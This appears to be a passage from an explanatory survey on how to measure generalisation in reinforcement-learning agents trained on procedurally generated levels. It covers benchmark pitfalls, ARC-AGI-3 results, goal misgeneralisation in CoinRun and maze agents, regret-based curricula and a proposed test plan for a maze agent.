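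| SynthAPI, 27-billion-parameter model | Withheld generated apps | Up 48.0 points | ASTRA-Bench | Down 0.9 points |
| SIMA 2 | Its ten training environments | About twice SIMA 1's success rate | Minecraft | 26 of 50 types of task completed at least once |

The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Even within a row, the score on the nearest test is a poor guide to the score on the farthest. The XLand agent lost 9 points between the generated and the hand-made tasks, while the Frogs agents lost all their points. A small loss can also mean that the distant test was easy. For example, one of XLand's hand-made tasks rewarded the agent for staying where it was.

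The kind of difference between training and test also varies. The test on the physical hand used the same task as the simulation but different physics, while ASTRA-Bench used different software and tasks. Only the last four rows include a test that the generator's designers did not build.

### New seeds, old assumptions

Suppose a maze agent solves 80% of 1,000 mazes from new seeds. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the score is a fairly precise measure of how well the agent does on that generator's mazes. The result also makes it unlikely that the agent is replaying stored routes. But the test mazes differ from the training mazes only in their seeds, so testing on a million of them would shrink the margin of error without showing how the agent does on mazes the generator doesn't make.

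When the same generator makes the training and test levels, both share its builder's assumptions. XLand's generated worlds had no inescapable pits, so the agent's habit of walking into holes showed up only in a hand-made world. Withholding whole kinds of environment from training makes the test more demanding, but if the same builder made them all, they still share some of the builder's assumptions. For example, SynthAPI's withheld apps came from the same language model and prompts as its training apps.

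Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks made purely by procedural generation are not a good way to make progress on zero-shot generalisation. This seems right for claims about general ability, but it may go too far for the narrower question of memorisation, because testing on new seeds in Procgen showed how many levels an agent needs before it stops relying on familiar ones.

### Scores that move when the agent does not

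An adaptive curriculum makes training scores hard to compare over time. Under the 2018 arcade rule, an agent might win half its games at difficulty 0.2 and later win half at difficulty 0.8. Its win rate would be the same even though it had improved a great deal. If the program made the levels easier, the win rate could rise even if the agent had learned nothing. Researchers can avoid this by setting aside a fixed set of levels before training and scoring every saved version of the agent on it.

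Impossible levels lower an agent's average score, which makes scores misleading when test sets contain different shares of them. Suppose agent A solves 72% of a test set in which 20% of the levels are impossible, and agent B solves 76% of another set in which 5% are. A has solved 90% of the possible levels and B only 80%, so A did better despite its lower score. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, which is a good reason to test both agents on the same set. Deleting every level that no agent has solved removes the impossible levels, but it also removes levels that are merely hard.

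A search program can determine whether a maze has a route to the exit. When no program can check whether a task is solvable, people can attempt it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, was solved by at least two people.

Dividing an agent's score by the score of a reference agent can even change which of two agents looks better. In this invented example, the references score 100 and 40 points on two games in one case, and 60 and 100 in the other:

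| Agent | Points, game 1 | Points, game 2 | Average share of references 100 and 40 | Average share of references 60 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 70% | 85% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 80% | 70% |

Switching from the first pair of references to the second moves the lead from B to A, although neither agent has changed. XLand and SynthAPI both scale scores by what other trained agents achieved. This is a reasonable way to combine scores from tasks with very different maximums, as long as the researchers keep the references fixed and also publish the raw points.

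A validation set becomes less reliable the more researchers use it to choose between agents. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 60%, and a researcher tests each on 100 validation levels. Through luck alone, the best of them will typically score about 69%, then fall back to about 60% on new levels. An endless generator can fix this problem by supplying new validation levels for every comparison, but it can't stop the researcher from repeatedly choosing whichever agent best suits the kinds of levels it tends to produce.

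Hand-made tests avoid the generator's biases but reflect their designers' choices. The XLand agent earned no reward on six of 42 hand-made tasks, and three of those six required it to lead another player somewhere. If the designers had written ten such tasks instead of three, and the agent had failed them all, it would have earned some reward on 36 of 49 tasks (73%) instead of 36 of 42 (86%). Because the percentage from a small hand-made set depends heavily on which skills its designers thought to include, the list of failures is often more useful.

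### What a finite number of levels leaves unsettled

The problems so far concern measurement, but *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with training itself. The best policy for a finite set of training levels may do badly on new levels, even when both come from the same generator.

Their example is a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. With enough practice on a fixed set of zoos, the robot learns to read those maps perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better, although it was the worse method in every training zoo.

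The map contains all the information the robot needs, but a robot that has seen only a few maps can't be sure how to read a new one. Several different ways of reading maps fit everything it saw in training. In effect, it is uncertain which of several possible worlds it is in. Ghosh and colleagues express this by treating the true environment M as hidden. If D is the evidence from the training levels and J_M(π) is the expected score of policy π in environment M, the expected test score is

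J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π),

where the sum runs over all environments that might be the real one. They call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden because of the agent's limited knowledge. The equation assumes that the probabilities P(M | D) start from a correct prior belief about which environments are likely.

An agent that acts well under this uncertainty will usually change its behaviour when an attempt fails. Suppose an agent faces two doors in a new maze, and its training levels suggest an 80% chance that the exit is behind the left one. It can keep trying until it finds the exit:

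- If it always chooses the left door, it never gets out of 20% of such mazes.
- If it tries the left door and then the right, it needs 1.2 attempts on average.
- If it has no memory, its best policy is to choose the left door at random two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average.

The last figure comes from the average number of attempts the agent needs. If it picks the left door with probability q, that average is 0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 2/3. With more options, the average is smallest when the agent picks each one with probability proportional to the square root of its belief that the option is correct.

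Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item and could keep guessing until it was right, losing a point for every mistake. An agent trained by a standard method kept repeating the same wrong answer. A version that guessed at random after its first mistake did better on new pictures, and so did a version that worked through the remaining answers in order. All three scored the same on the training pictures, so that score gave no reason to prefer one over another.

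This may help explain Keshari's finding that Procgen agents in Miner did far better when they drew their actions at random than when they always took the most likely one. Random choice can free an agent that would otherwise repeat a mistake forever. But Ghosh and colleagues proved that an agent that adds the same kind of randomness everywhere can still perform arbitrarily badly, because it should experiment when it is unsure and act decisively when it is sure.

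A method called LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each one for departing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels in three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on unseen mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

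Training on an endless generator reduces an agent's uncertainty about the generator's own levels, because the agent keeps seeing new ones, but it helps much less with levels the generator never makes. In those levels, the agent has to work out what to do as it plays, as AdA practised doing through repeated trials with hidden rules.

### Can unlimited practice buy skill?

A sceptic could still deny that a high score, even on a withheld kind of environment, shows general intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data, without necessarily making the system better at learning. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that are useful elsewhere, but a chess program may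 have no other use.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. By this standard, an agent that learns a game in ten minutes after a century of practice on similar games is less intelligent than one that learns it in ten minutes after a day of practice.

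Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are also new to its developers. The second kind is a stricter test because developers can prepare a system for whatever they expect. The XLand researchers withheld their hand-made tasks from training, but they had written those tasks and built the simulator themselves. Chollet places tests on new CoinRun levels at the lowest grade, *local generalisation*, in which a system handles new examples of a familiar task. *Broad generalisation* means handling situations the developers could not have foreseen, across a whole field of activity, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

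One reply is that the distinction may matter less in practice as training becomes broader. If a generator covered nearly every kind of software that an office uses, almost any new task would be familiar in some way, and an employer might not care whether the agent was "really" generalising. Chollet partly agrees, since he considers task performance a perfectly good measure when people only want the system to do a task specified in advance. He objects to it when they expect the system to cope with changes that nobody planned for.

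Broad training can also make learning more efficient, which is the quality Chollet wants to measure. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) withheld the training signal for one skill, such as judging king safety in chess, while a model learned everything else. The researchers then restored the signal and measured how much training the model needed to reach a set level of competence. When they restored it at the point where a model that had practised the skill all along would have reached that level, the model needed 30% as much training as an untrained model in chess, 24% in ordinary web text and 38% in a written notation for molecules. More general training reduced the amount further.

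The models still needed some specific practice, since the chess models were below the required level when the signal returned. The result therefore supports a moderate version of the reply, that broad training can greatly reduce the practice needed for new skills but does not always eliminate it. Whether that counts as intelligence depends on whether we hold the earlier training against the system, as Chollet does. For deciding whether to use an agent, the amount of training it needs for the next skill may matter more than the amount it has already had.

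### ARC-AGI-3: games built by hand

The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of Chollet's argument. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026. Its turn-based games have no instructions or stated goal, so an agent has to explore, work out the rules and discover what counts as winning. According to the launch text in Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, human game designers made every environment by hand. The organisers keep the games used for official scores private.

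The benchmark also counts actions, since an agent that needs thousands of moves to discover a rule has learned it inefficiently. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By 20 November, the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 100% for OpenAI (GPT-6.2), 99.09% for Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) and 97.72% for Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2).

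The scores depend greatly on the surrounding software. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, called the provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for two other models:

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
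|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that GPT-5.6 scored much higher when the set-up retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Better ways of running the models therefore explain part of the rise since May, but not all of it, because scores in the standard set-up also rose a great deal.

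With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many as the baseline on average. This is strong evidence that a general model can work out unfamiliar rules quickly, and it meets Chollet's demand for efficiency within each game. But counting actions does not account for what the model learned beforehand. A developer could also generate thousands of similar games for practice without seeing a hidden one, and the scores do not show how much of the result came from such practice and how much from general progress.

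*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern, that Chollet's benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. ARC Prize does not treat success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed, predictable rules and definite endings. The benchmark is still a demanding test for an agent trained on generated levels, since other people designed the games and nobody tells the agent what to do.

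### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that handles new levels skilfully may still be pursuing something other than what its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the standard version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and the only reward is for reaching it. The agent learned to dodge enemies and get to the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, it usually ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

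This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, but during training "go to the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour, and the second was apparently easier to learn. An agent pursuing either goal would have scored the same on any number of new levels with the coin at the end.

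To find out more precisely what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept running right in all 114 cases, but its predictions of future reward were highest just before the wall. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

The usual success rate can hide this failure, because the coin is often in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, only slightly above a baseline agent's 55.50%. The researchers thought the difference might come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive and avoiding obstacles.

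In this game, a small amount of variety in the coin's position was the remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in or near the top right corner during training, the agent used the corner as a guide, and it kept doing so until the cheese appeared over quite a large area.

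Training levels are sometimes consistent with more than one goal. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether the colour or the shape mattered. A designer who cares which one the agent follows has to include levels where the colour and the shape are on different objects.

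### Regret as a way to find the telling levels

Designers often don't know which substitute goal an agent will learn, so they can't always make the necessary levels by hand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a regret-based teacher to find them. If an agent ignores cheese that has moved, its regret on that level is high, because another policy could have reached the cheese. The teacher favours high-regret levels, so it tends to choose more like that one.

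Ordinary training can provably fail. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese, scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average, so if training stops once an agent is that close, it may stop with this one. In a new setting where the cheese is nearly always elsewhere, the same agent could fail almost every time.

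In theory, training for minimax regret limits how far an agent's average score on the generator's levels can fall below the best achievable. If the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, the shortfall is at most ε on any mixture of those levels. The simple form of this theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. When part of the level is hidden, the bound must also include the regret that no policy could avoid.

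Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of generated maze. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels in this maze usually had few keys and many chests, so an agent could do well by gathering keys greedily, which wastes time when keys are plentiful.

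Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes unless the true goal conflicted with its substitute in about 10% of training levels. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. Regret-based methods generally needed fewer of these levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with any version of robust PLR or ACCEL learned the right goal when 1% of training levels had this conflict. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret succeeded in all three mazes even when the conflict occurred in just one level in 100,000.

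Computing exact regret, however, requires a program that can solve every level. When ACCEL had to estimate regret from the best score seen so far, it did worse than domain randomisation in the chest maze. Agents rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate understated how much better they could have done. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate that identifies difficult levels better, and a teacher that gets more frequent feedback while building a level. The two combined consistently did better than existing methods, especially in larger environments.

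Choosing levels by learnability, as SFL does, might have a different weakness. If an agent never reaches the moved cheese, SFL would skip the levels that could correct the agent's behaviour. Accidental successes might prevent this, as they would in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability-based training for this problem.

Replaying levels also could not help when every training level had the cheese in the corner. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if someone had allowed in advance for its edits to move the cheese. The reward must also be correct on the unusual levels. Otherwise, the teacher will train the agent just as efficiently towards the wrong goal. *CoinRun* describes an alternative for cases where no such reward is available. Its agent learned to seek the moved coin by continuing to train on the new levels without any reward information there.

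### A test plan for a maze agent

Suppose a team has a generator with 40 kinds of maze task, including doors with keys, crates to push and ice to slide on. The team wants to know whether an adaptive curriculum produces an agent that can handle unfamiliar mazes. It should fix the tests before training starts:

1. Train on 32 kinds, and withhold 1,000 seeds from each as a check for memorisation.
2. Withhold four more kinds for choosing settings, and the last four for the final test. Close relatives must stay together, so that an agent doesn't practise one key puzzle and take its test on another.
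3. Ask four outside designers for 50 tasks each. Give them the controls and the simulator, but not the generator or its levels, and keep their tasks sealed until the end.
4. Make a set of levels that separate the intended goal from likely substitutes. If the exit is usually green and far from the start, include exits that are red or nearby.
5. Check that every test level is solvable, by search where possible and otherwise by having people play it.

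The comparison should count all the computation each method uses. If the adaptive agent uses 70 GPU-hours to learn and 30 to choose levels, an agent trained by domain randomisation should get 100 hours to learn. A third agent should train for as long on the levels the adaptive run selected, but in shuffled order, to show whether their order mattered or only their difficulty. A fourth should train with the same computation on a single kind of maze. The team should also test random play and a general-purpose model with no maze training, and repeat every training run several times.

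All the agents should choose their actions by the same method during testing, and the team should state what it is. Besides the average, the team should report raw success rates for each kind of task and for the worst tenth of levels. After the zero-shot test, it should also let each agent practise on the designers' tasks and record how many attempts the agent needs to become reliable. An agent that starts badly but learns three times as fast as a new one has gained something that a zero-shot score would not show.

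The team should write down in advance what would count against its claim. With 200 designers' tasks and success rates near 50%, chance produces a difference of 10 points or more between two equally good agents about once in 20 comparisons. The team might therefore require a lead of at least 10 points over the agent trained on one kind of maze. These are the main outcomes to watch for:

| Result | Conclusion |
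|---|---|
| High scores on new seeds, but no lead on the four withheld kinds | Variety in training did not produce a skill that carries over to new kinds |
| A lead on the withheld kinds, but none on the designers' tasks | The skill probably depends on the generator's style |
| A lead on both, but no advantage over domain randomisation | The training generalises, but the curriculum deserves no credit |
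| Skilful movement to a green object that is not the exit | The agent has learned the wrong goal |

If the agent passes all of these tests, the team could adapt its controls and observations and try it on games such as those in ARC-AGI-3. A failure there would be hard to interpret, because the maze agent might fail only because it can't read a different kind of screen. Failing to beat the one-maze agent on the designers' tasks would be much stronger evidence against generalisation, because both agents already know the controls and images those tasks use.
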